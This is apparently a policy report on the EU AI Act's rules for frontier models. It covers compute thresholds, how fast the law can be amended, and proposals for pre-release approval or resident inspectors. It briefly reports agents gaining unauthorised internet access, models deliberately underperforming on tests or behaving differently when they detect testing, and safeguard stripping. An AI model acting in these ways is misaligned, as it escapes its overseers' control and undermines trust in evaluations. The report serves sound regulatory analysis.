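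For the 70-billion-parameter model, the limit is 2.1 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Additional training of about 3.7 × 10^24 operations would bring the modified model's total to 10^25, the threshold for the top tier.

The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were this large. The rule suits companies that substantially retrain a model, but many dangerous changes take little compute. Someone can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, without becoming a provider. The Commission set the limit partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effect of larger modifications, which implies that the developer should plan for smaller ones.

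### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available first filter for models that deserve scrutiny. A developer can calculate it before training, when no capability test is possible. A run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks is hard to hide, and outsiders can in principle check the figure without seeing how the model works. Because compute is expensive, the threshold does not affect small companies.

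Compute also roughly tracks capability. Erben, Heim and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs generally produced models better at predicting text. Compute helps predict average performance across many benchmarks, but it is not a reliable guide to individual tasks. This limits its usefulness for safety, because regulators worry about particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

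Compute's advantage of being hard to hide is still partly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to verify the compute that companies report.

### What has weakened the test

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Erben and colleagues give DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as examples. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 was close to the best models of its time, but by the formula its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

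Developers also gain more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes after the main training run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this stage used about 20% of R1's compute. The Act counts that compute, but an operation in reinforcement learning may improve a particular skill much more than one in the main run. A company could keep improving the same base model this way while barely changing its total compute.

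The Act does not count the computation a model uses to answer a question. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, many models have worked through problems at length before answering, and they often do better with more time. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much users spend on running them.

Distillation is the most direct way to stay below the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the compute used to train the stronger model does not count. The 70-billion-parameter model could learn much of what a frontier model can do and still be at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The exclusion is understandable, since counting the stronger model's compute would put even a tiny model for summarising emails in the top tier. But it makes the compute figure least informative for models that get their abilities from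 other models.

The largest models now far exceed the threshold. The biggest known training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the threshold. Erben and colleagues found that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that pace has continued, the largest runs in late 2026 use several times 10^27 FLOP, more than 300 times the threshold.

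### How many models are above the line?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and two with more than 10^26. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

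Erben and colleagues made shorter-term forecasts for the Joint Research Centre, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. These ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range to help anyone plan staffing. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, by April 2026 tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

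All these figures are rough, because few companies publish their training compute. Epoch AI looks for candidates among recent releases, leaderboards and popular downloads. The figures also differ from the number of models the AI Office must supervise, because some models are available only outside the EU and the Commission treats later versions that a company builds on the same main training run as one model. On the other hand, the forecasts leave out models that other companies have modified.

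Most frontier developers have several models, so the number of companies will grow more slowly than the number of models, but each model needs its own risk assessment. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the AI Office's safety team would have more than four models for each of its 38 people. Many of those models would be old or unremarkable, and time spent on them would leave the team less time for frontier models.

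### What could replace the threshold, or add to it?

The alternatives differ most in how they treat models that are not the latest and largest. The table shows how each alternative treats three models: the 400-billion-parameter model, now well behind the frontier; the 70-billion-parameter model, distilled until it nearly matches the frontier; and a large company's new model, still in training, which will use 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

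| Trigger | Older 400-billion model | Distilled 70-billion model | New model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (current rule) | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Capability test against the current frontier | Missed | Caught | Missed until testing is possible |
| Number of users | Depends on popularity | Depends on popularity | Missed |
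| Size of the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Caught |

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, so that the AI Office can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This would be simple, but if compute grows four- to five-fold a year, that growth would offset the increase in less than two years. Kumar and Manning expect 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

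A moving threshold would last longer than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. A small office could plan for that workload, but companies would find it harder to plan because a rival's larger run could change their legal position. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading developers might time their disclosures to influence the threshold.

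A deeper problem with following the frontier is that a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen can still do so after a competitor trains a larger one. Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts, sometimes with the help of newer models, so an ability that was once risky may become less so. This is more convincing for cyberattacks, where companies can fix the flaws that a model finds, than for biology, where vaccines and other defences take much longer. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a moving threshold, but its examples of systemic risk favour a fixed level of danger.

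Capability tests would address that danger more directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in another study for the Joint Research Centre, propose a method based on benchmarks, with experts from several disciplines overseeing the choice of tests. They would update the method every six months and guard against companies deliberately making their models underperform. Tests could catch distilled and efficient models whatever their training compute. But tests can't give the AI Office notice before training, and the results depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's capabilities and how much reasoning time they allow it.

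The number of users measures a different kind of risk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, also written for the Joint Research Centre, gives the example of bias, which matters more when a model is widely used. A popular model of modest ability could do this kind of harm at scale. But a user count would have missed Anthropic's Mythos while only selected organisations had access. It also works poorly for downloadable models, because their developers cannot see how many people run them.

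The EU could instead regulate companies above a certain revenue or research budget. Accountants already audit these figures, which do not depend on how a company trains its models or whether it releases them. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to developers that both have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

A company test would miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model, and a revenue test would miss a well-funded start-up with few sales. Research spending is a better measure for start-ups, but it would cover large companies whose AI work has little to do with frontier models. Chapter V attaches its duties to models, so any of these tests would require an amendment.

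Compute still seems the best trigger for notification, because no other measure works before training begins. Capability tests are better for deciding which models need the full set of duties and which small ones the AI Office should designate. The Act already allows this combination, since the Commission can add benchmarks to the threshold as well as change the compute figure.

### Has the Commission moved to change it?

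Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had considered updating the threshold but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission can change the number by delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. It was unclear whether that meant postponing the criteria beyond 2026. A higher threshold would spare the AI Office many models behind the frontier, but it would not help catch distilled models close to the frontier. The Office needs good criteria, and enough staff to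 apply them, to catch those models.

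## Can the rules be changed as fast as the models improve?

Some of them can. Without a new law, the Commission can rewrite its guidelines in a few months and change the compute threshold in less than a year. It cannot change the four duties of a frontier developer, make them clearly apply to models that a company never releases, or give itself new powers. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to make those changes. Their first amendment took about eight months and mainly postponed rules for other kinds of AI.

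### Why law tends to lag

David Collingridge gave the classic account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Frontier AI fits both halves of this dilemma. In 2021 the Commission could have regulated general-purpose models with little disruption to anyone, but few officials saw the need. The need is easier to see now, but withdrawing a leading model would disrupt thousands of businesses.

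Better forecasting would help with the first half, but experts find it hard too. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explained that this already seemed much too low, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The two sets are not strictly comparable, but her first guess may have been better than her revised view. Lawmakers have a much harder job, because they have to write a number into a statute and leave it there for years.

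### How fast are the models improving?

Cotra's forecast used a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The earlier trend, from 2019 to 2025, was slower, with a doubling time of about seven months according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

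If the current rate held, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months. The table shows this growth factor for three periods that matter for the Act.

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for Parliament and the Council to consider a delegated act | 6 | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| The Digital Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | 8 | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
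| December 2026 to the Act's first major review in August 2028 | 20 | 5.6 | 47 times |

The original Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, which is also about 5.6 doublings at the older rate of one every seven months. The August 2028 review is therefore about as many doublings away now as the Act's entry into force was when the Commission proposed it.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A plausible systematic error in the human times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

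The models' rate of improvement may also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

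### Why task length does not measure risk

A model that can complete tasks 47 times as long is not 47 times more dangerous. Equal numbers of doublings in the time horizon also need not represent equal progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

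The tasks also favour what models do best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models by trial and error. Models do worse where success takes judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

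Real work is messier than a benchmark, and succeeding half the time is a low standard of reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

Harm depends on more than how long a task takes. An expert might write dangerous advice about a pathogen in ten minutes, while a month of bookkeeping is harmless. Harm also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards it has and how well potential targets can defend themselves.

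By August 2028, developers will probably have models that can work alone on far larger projects than today's models can, and officials will need to have noticed well before then. A rule that sets a fixed number of computing operations will need changing much sooner than a duty to assess risks with state-of-the-art methods, which can stay the same while the methods change.

### Seven ways to change the rules

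The table lists the routes roughly from fastest to slowest. The times come from what has happened so far, except for the delegated act, where the AI Act sets the waiting period.

| Route | Who decides | Who can block it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | Commission | Nobody, but courts need not follow them | About 3 months from consultation to publication in 2025 |
| Implementing act | Commission | A committee of member states | About 5 months from public draft to adoption for the Scientific Panel's rules |
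| Delegated act | Commission | Parliament or the Council | Drafting, then 3 to 6 months |
| Revised Code of Practice | Experts draft it; the Commission assesses it | Companies can decline to sign | About 9 months for the first Code |
| Amendment | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Either of them | 8 months for the Omnibus; 39 for the original Act |
| Amendment after a scheduled review | The same, after a Commission report | The same | After August 2028 at the earliest |
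| Technical standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The Commission can decline to recognise them | More than 3 years so far for the high-risk rules |

**Delegated acts** are the AI Act's main tool for keeping up with technology. The Commission can use them to change the compute threshold or add benchmarks to it (Article 51), revise the criteria for designating a model (Article 52), and update the lists of required documentation (Article 53). Under the amended Article 97, as published by the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. If both say early that they will not object, the delegated act can take effect sooner. They can accept or reject a delegated act but not amend it, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt them at any time.

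The list of powers in Article 97 does not include Article 55, so the Commission can change which developers have the heaviest duties but not the duties themselves. It can change the threshold quickly and has had that power since August 2024, but two years later it had not used it.

The Commission could make more use of **implementing acts**. Article 56 lets it adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. These rules would bind every frontier developer, including those that refused to sign the Code, and would not need a vote in Parliament. But the Commission has already found the Code adequate, so it would have to explain what had changed. A company might also argue that lawmakers intended the power only as a substitute for a failed first Code.

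The Omnibus made that explanation somewhat easier by requiring the Commission to regularly monitor whether codes meet their objectives and publish its assessment of whether they are adequate. The same amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. According to the recitals, codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. The change saves a step when the Code is updated, but the Commission loses a way to extend the Code to companies that have not signed it.

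**Scheduled reviews** are slow and mostly concern other parts of the Act. Article 112 requires the European Commission to check the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, but not the rules for models. The Commission must report by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It must report on the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency, by August 2029, and on enforcement by August 2031.

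None of these reports changes the law. At most, the Commission attaches a proposal, which Parliament and the Council then start negotiating. But the Commission can act before the reports are due. Under Article 112, it must also propose amendments when new technology makes them necessary, and it proposed the Omnibus more than three and a half years before the review of the whole Act was due.

### What the Digital Omnibus shows about speed

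The Omnibus is the only case that shows how long amending the Act takes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but a dispute over the annex that lists products under EU safety law delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, lists the result as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

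That was six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The Omnibus postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for systems inside other products. Lawmakers used this fairly fast route because, according to the recitals in the text of the European Parliament and Council, technical standards were late, as were the national arrangements for supervising companies and checking their products.

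The AI Office gained considerable powers over AI systems. Besides products such as ChatGPT, it now supervises systems that a company builds on the models of another company in the same group, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. In addition to the inspections and daily penalties already described, it can:

- order a company to keep data and documents that an investigation may need;
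- make a company's promises binding, and fine it for breaking them;
- reclaim the full cost of its work on a case from a company that broke the rules.

The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but only within the normal budget procedure.

The rules for frontier developers' models did not change. The final text published by the Council of the EU does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which set the threshold and the duties, or Articles 88 to 94 and 101, which set out the fines and the Commission's powers over models. Enforcement for models began on 2 August, as planned. Lawmakers considered amendments to the Act for eight months, during which OpenAI's agents were already gaining unauthorised internet access and Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public. But the Commission had chosen the scope of the amendments before either event, and the July incidents came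 after the final votes.

The Omnibus was quicker on one new harm. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X after sexually explicit manipulated images, made with its Grok tool, appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's proposal had not included a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent, but Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, along with a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December, less than a year after the scandal. Lawmakers could move this quickly because there were clear victims, a bill was already under negotiation, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the product.

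Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that they only gave the EU more time. People who want stricter rules can accept much of that criticism, because a postponement leaves the disagreement unresolved.

Eight months is probably close to the fastest that a contested amendment can pass. Everyone faced the same deadline, and many companies welcomed the delay. The eight months also don't include the time the Commission spent preparing its proposal. A bill to extend the duties to internal models would have no deadline and would face well-funded opponents. If it took 18 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would double five times in that period at METR's rate, a 32-fold increase.

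### Has the Act already shown that it can adapt?

Uuk argues that the Act handles change better than its critics say. Besides the response to ChatGPT, Uuk points to the Act's broad duties, whose details are left to a Code that is "a mechanism for updating expectations without reopening the law". Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft the Code, so the process can draw on considerable outside expertise.

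ChatGPT appeared while the AI Act was still under negotiation, so Parliament and the Council could write a new chapter without using delegated acts or a Code. This shows that EU lawmakers can respond to a surprise while they are still negotiating a law, but it is weak evidence of how the EU will respond to the next one once the Act is finished.

Uuk's point about broad duties is stronger. Nobody had to amend Article 55 when models began to reason at length or direct other software, because "systemic risk" and "state of the art" already covered the new methods. The next version of the Code could add near misses to incident reporting or require more detail about risk tiers. The Commission could amend the ageing threshold by delegated act.

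Other changes need an amendment. They include settling whether the duties cover models that stay inside a company, letting the Commission order a developer to redo a poor risk assessment, and allowing inspections in cases about models. Amendments are slow, which is unfortunate because these changes matter most if models become dangerous before release. Updating the Code faster would do little to close these gaps.

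### Could the law update itself?

Several designs would let the Act's rules adapt without a new legislative process. Most would require an amendment to the Act, so lawmakers would have to go through the slow procedure once to make later changes quicker.

**Automatic reviews.** The simplest reform would add the rules for models to the yearly check that Article 112 already requires for banned practices. The Commission could start doing this voluntarily now. An alert from the Scientific Panel or a serious incident at a developer could also trigger a review. Because a review only produces a report, which can be ignored, the law could require the Commission either to propose a change within three months or to publish its reasons for not doing so.

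The law could tie its thresholds to a published measure that moves with the technology, instead of fixing a number. It could set the threshold relative to the largest training run, or place a model in the top tier once its time horizon passed, say, 24 hours. The time-horizon test would work badly in court, because a company could dispute its classification for years. With an error of 2.3 times in either direction, a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

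There is also a constitutional problem, because a doctrine dating from the Court of Justice's 1958 *Meroni* judgment bars EU institutions from handing broad policy discretion to outside bodies. If a change to METR's tasks gave several companies new legal duties, those companies would have a good case that a private organisation was making EU law.

An index would be more useful for starting a review. The rules could require the Commission to re-examine the threshold each time task length had doubled twice since the last check. At the current rate, reviews would come about every seven months, and at the older rate, about every 14. This relies on the growth rate, which held up well in ErnestScribbler's analysis, and much less on any one model's exact horizon. If the index were wrong, the result would be an unnecessary report rather than an unjustified fine.

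A **sunset clause** ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, so an outdated rule cannot stay in force through inaction alone. But a useful rule may lapse because of an unrelated dispute, or lawmakers may renew the old text because they have run out of time to write a better one. In 2021 the EU temporarily allowed messaging services to scan for child abuse material. The permission was due to end in August 2024, but lawmakers extended it to April 2026 because the permanent law was not ready.

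If the frontier developers' duties expired automatically, companies that disliked them could try to block the renewal. A sunset clause would be safer on an exemption, such as the one for research before release, because the companies that benefit from it would have to make the case for keeping it. The Act already puts a mild sunset clause on the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. That power lasts five years at a time but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

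**Emergency powers.** The Commission can use interim measures to deal with a single dangerous model, but the Act has no fast way to change a rule for everyone. Some other EU laws let the Commission adopt an implementing act that applies at once and stays in force for up to six months. The Commission must put the act before the member states' committee within 14 days and repeal it if the committee votes against it. Some laws have a similar procedure for delegated acts.

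Adding this to the AI Act would let the Commission require all frontier developers to restrict a certain function while they fixed a problem, such as a new hacking technique that worked with many companies' models. Officials might use the power too readily, or renew a temporary rule so often that it became permanent. A clear definition of an emergency and a limit of one renewal would reduce that risk. The power would also be useless if the AI Office learned about the danger too late, so incident reporting is at least as important as speed.

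### What speed costs

A rule that changes often is harder to obey. A frontier training run lasts months and can cost hundreds of millions of euros, so its developer needs to know beforehand which duties will apply. Even a change that helps companies can cause trouble. Until a few days before 2 August 2026, the Omnibus left companies with high-risk products unsure which deadline was legally in force. A careful company may have paid for compliance work it did not yet need, while a competitor that counted on the delay saved the money.

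Notice periods would solve part of this. A new threshold could apply only to training runs that begin at least three months after the Commission adopts it. Notice periods would not work for urgent safety measures, because they would delay them, but such measures should be rare. Reviews at a fixed time, such as every spring, would also help because companies can plan for them more easily than for unscheduled ones.

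Democratic control is the harder problem, because the fastest routes generally involve the fewest elected politicians. Parliament has no vote on guidelines, the Code or implementing acts, and it can only accept or reject a delegated act. Much of the Code's influence comes from companies that helped shape it and could refuse to sign. If the Commission made most of its policy this way, officials and the companies they supervise would settle questions that affect everyone, such as how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

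Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sensibly lets lawmakers delegate only the "non-essential" parts of a law. Officials can reasonably be left to set compute figures, benchmarks and reporting forms and update them often, subject to a veto. Whether the state should regulate research before release, or be able to forbid it, is a political choice that Parliament and the Council should make themselves, even if it takes them 18 months. That is a reason for the Commission to propose such changes well before the 2028 review, to leave time for a proper debate.

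## Should a new model need official approval or resident inspectors?

Under the AI Act, a frontier developer can release a model whenever it decides the model is ready, without asking the Commission. Three proposals would limit that freedom. An authority could approve each model before release, officials could work permanently inside the companies, or the companies could agree among themselves to slow down. Support for all three grew in 2026, some of it from the companies. Each would need new law to work well. Approval would also need a test that shows a highly capable model is safe, which nobody has yet and no law can supply.

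### How approval would work

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models need a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model it found too dangerous. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

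Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the proposal would require developers to publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a system card (a description of a model's abilities and test results) for each high-risk model. Each developer would also hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

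By July, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published plans similar to Anthropic's. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three plans backed independent testing and a US-led body but differed on Washington's role.

An EU approval scheme would need little new paperwork, because signatories of the Code already write a Model Report. The company would submit the full report and wait for approval before releasing the model. The AI Office would assess the report and the Commission would decide, unless lawmakers gave the decision to another body. The law would also have to define what level of risk is acceptable, which the Code leaves to each company.

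Time limits for approval could follow those in EU merger control. The Commission normally has 25 working days to clear a merger or open an in-depth investigation, which usually takes up to 90 more working days. If it misses the deadline, the companies can go ahead. An AI scheme with the same stages could clear ordinary models in about five weeks. But lawmakers would have to decide what happens when the deadline passes without a decision. With automatic approval, a dangerous model could reach the market because the Office was too short-staffed to finish its review. Automatic refusal could keep safe models off the market for the same reason.

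If approval were required before a large training run, there would be no model to test, so the regulator would judge the company's plan: how much compute it will use, how it will isolate the model and protect the weights, and when it will pause training to run tests. The EU already does something similar in biology. Laboratories need official consent before they start work with the more dangerous genetically modified microorganisms, and the authority has 45 or 90 days to answer, depending mainly on whether the premises are new to it.

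Approval before training would come early enough to prevent harm during training, unlike approval before release. But developers often settle the size of a run only days before it starts, so they would have to apply with provisional plans. The EU could also do little about training outside Europe if the company never planned to release the model.

### Does AI have tests like those for medicines and aircraft?

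The EU already requires approval for many products. Companies seeking EU-wide approval for a medicine apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and aircraft manufacturers apply to the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

| | New medicine | New large aircraft | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Clinical trials | Engineering analysis, ground tests and flight tests | Tests of capabilities and safeguards |
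| Who would decide | Commission, on the EMA's advice | EASA | Commission or another body |
| Standard | Benefits outweigh risks | Detailed specifications, including limits on the chance of failure | None agreed |
| Time | Up to 210 days of assessment, plus the company's time to answer questions and the Commission's to decide | Usually years; an application stays valid for five | Perhaps 25 working days for a simple case |

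Neither timetable would suit AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow almost fourfold in 210 days. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the whole regulatory pipeline in both the US and the EU, and he wants regulators to shorten that time.

Approving a model differs from approving a medicine more in the evidence available than in the time it takes. In a clinical trial, doctors give some patients the medicine and others a placebo or an existing treatment, and compare the results. The results are a good guide to how future patients will respond because the medicine stays the same after approval. Tests are a less reliable guide to how a model will behave after release, because it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and because users connect it to new tools and look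 for ways around its safeguards.

Aircraft certification depends on knowing how the parts fail. A large aircraft must be designed so that a catastrophic failure is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. That is too long to test by flying a prototype, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of components and from backup systems that fail independently of each other. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so testers depend much more on trying the model out.

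Testing a model is a poor way to detect rare failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than p, testers need about 3/p attempts without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million attempts. The result holds only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers deliberately look for requests that nobody tested.

An approval scheme would work best for models that are too weak to be dangerous, because existing tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that a capable model is safe. If skilled testers remove a model's safeguards, try hard for weeks and still get no useful help with a pathogen, the regulator can clear it for that risk with some confidence. Once a model can give that help, its safety depends on its safeguards, and the evidence that those work is much weaker.

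Supporters could reply that approval can improve the science. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 US law required companies to prove that medicines worked, which helped make controlled trials routine. An AI approval scheme would give companies a strong reason to pay for better tests. Until those tests exist, though, officials would have to decide close cases largely on judgement, and a company they refused could argue in court that the decision was arbitrary.

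A waiting period would be a better first step. A company would submit its full Model Report 25 working days before release and could go ahead unless the Commission objected. To object, the Commission would have to explain why it thought the risk might be too high, but it would not have to certify any model as safe. It already has most of the powers it would need. Signatories could agree to earlier reporting in a revised Code, but only an amendment to the AI Act could require every frontier developer to wait.

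### Hungary's proposal for resident teams

In October 2026, Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST, of EU experts. The experts would join companies' work during development and testing, assess the risks and intervene where necessary. They could slow or stop the development of a model they judged too risky, according to the Hungarian news site 444 (Bede, 2026).

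Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea on 1 December on his way into a meeting of EU telecoms ministers in Brussels. He wanted the EU to seek an international agreement on safe AI development and to move beyond studies and ministerial declarations. He pointed to similar ideas from Amodei but argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough. In the remarks Bede reports, he named no other government backing FAST and no company that had agreed to host a team. The paper has no legal force. Only the Commission can propose the necessary law, although a simple majority of governments in the Council can ask it to.

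Resident inspectors could act earlier than an official who reads a report before release. Inspectors with access to OpenAI's logs might have noticed the agents' unauthorised internet access two months before the Hugging Face break-in. They could also monitor internal models, which approval before release would not cover.

However, stopping development is a much greater power than observing it. A few officials could halt an expensive training run, possibly because of a misunderstanding. A sensible law would let the team order a short stop and require senior officials to confirm or lift it within days, with a right to go to court. The team would also need a clear standard for "too risky", so immature tests are a problem for this proposal too.

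Anthropic's own scheme is the closest thing to a company reply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that they would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November the work had begun and the White House had backed similar steps across the industry in an accord on superintelligence.

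These evaluators could find many of the same problems as FAST, but they could not order the company to fix them. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar David Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. A company can also change its mind about voluntary access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access, only days before Amodei promised to embed evaluators.

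### What bank and nuclear inspectors have that the EU would lack in California

The European Central Bank directly supervises more than 100 of the largest banks in participating countries. A joint team of ECB and national officials monitors each bank. The team normally works from its own offices rather than inside the bank, studying the bank's data, meeting its managers and sending in inspectors for weeks at a time. The ECB can demand documents, enter premises, require a bank to hold more capital, restrict its business and remove its managers.

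American regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks, which is closer to what Amodei and Hungary have in mind. But their presence is not enough to prevent large losses. In 2012, one US regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades made from its London office.

Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, gives its inspectors some of the strongest access rights in Europe. Under its 1957 treaty, they can at any time enter sites, see data and question people involved with nuclear material under its safeguards. If an operator resists, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In a serious case, the Commission can put the company under outside management for up to four months or take away its nuclear material.

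Euratom's inspectors have a narrower task than FAST would. They mainly check that nobody has diverted nuclear material, by measuring it and comparing the amounts with the operator's records. National authorities handle reactor safety. Inspectors at an AI company could similarly count its chips and check roughly how much compute it used, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a model would deceive its users.

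The ECB and Euratom can rely on national authorities and courts in Europe. In California, EU officials could not enter an office without permission or ask the local police to enforce a Commission order. The US government might also object to foreign officials seeing the weights of models it considers strategically important. Resident inspectors would therefore have more power over Mistral, in Paris, than over the companies behind the July incidents.

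European inspectors visit medicine factories on other continents because a manufacturer that refuses an inspection can lose the right to sell in the EU. The AI Act could similarly make accepting a resident inspection team a condition of selling a frontier model there. A company could still remove the team by leaving the European market, so this would give the EU less power than Euratom has, but a good deal more than a voluntary arrangement would.

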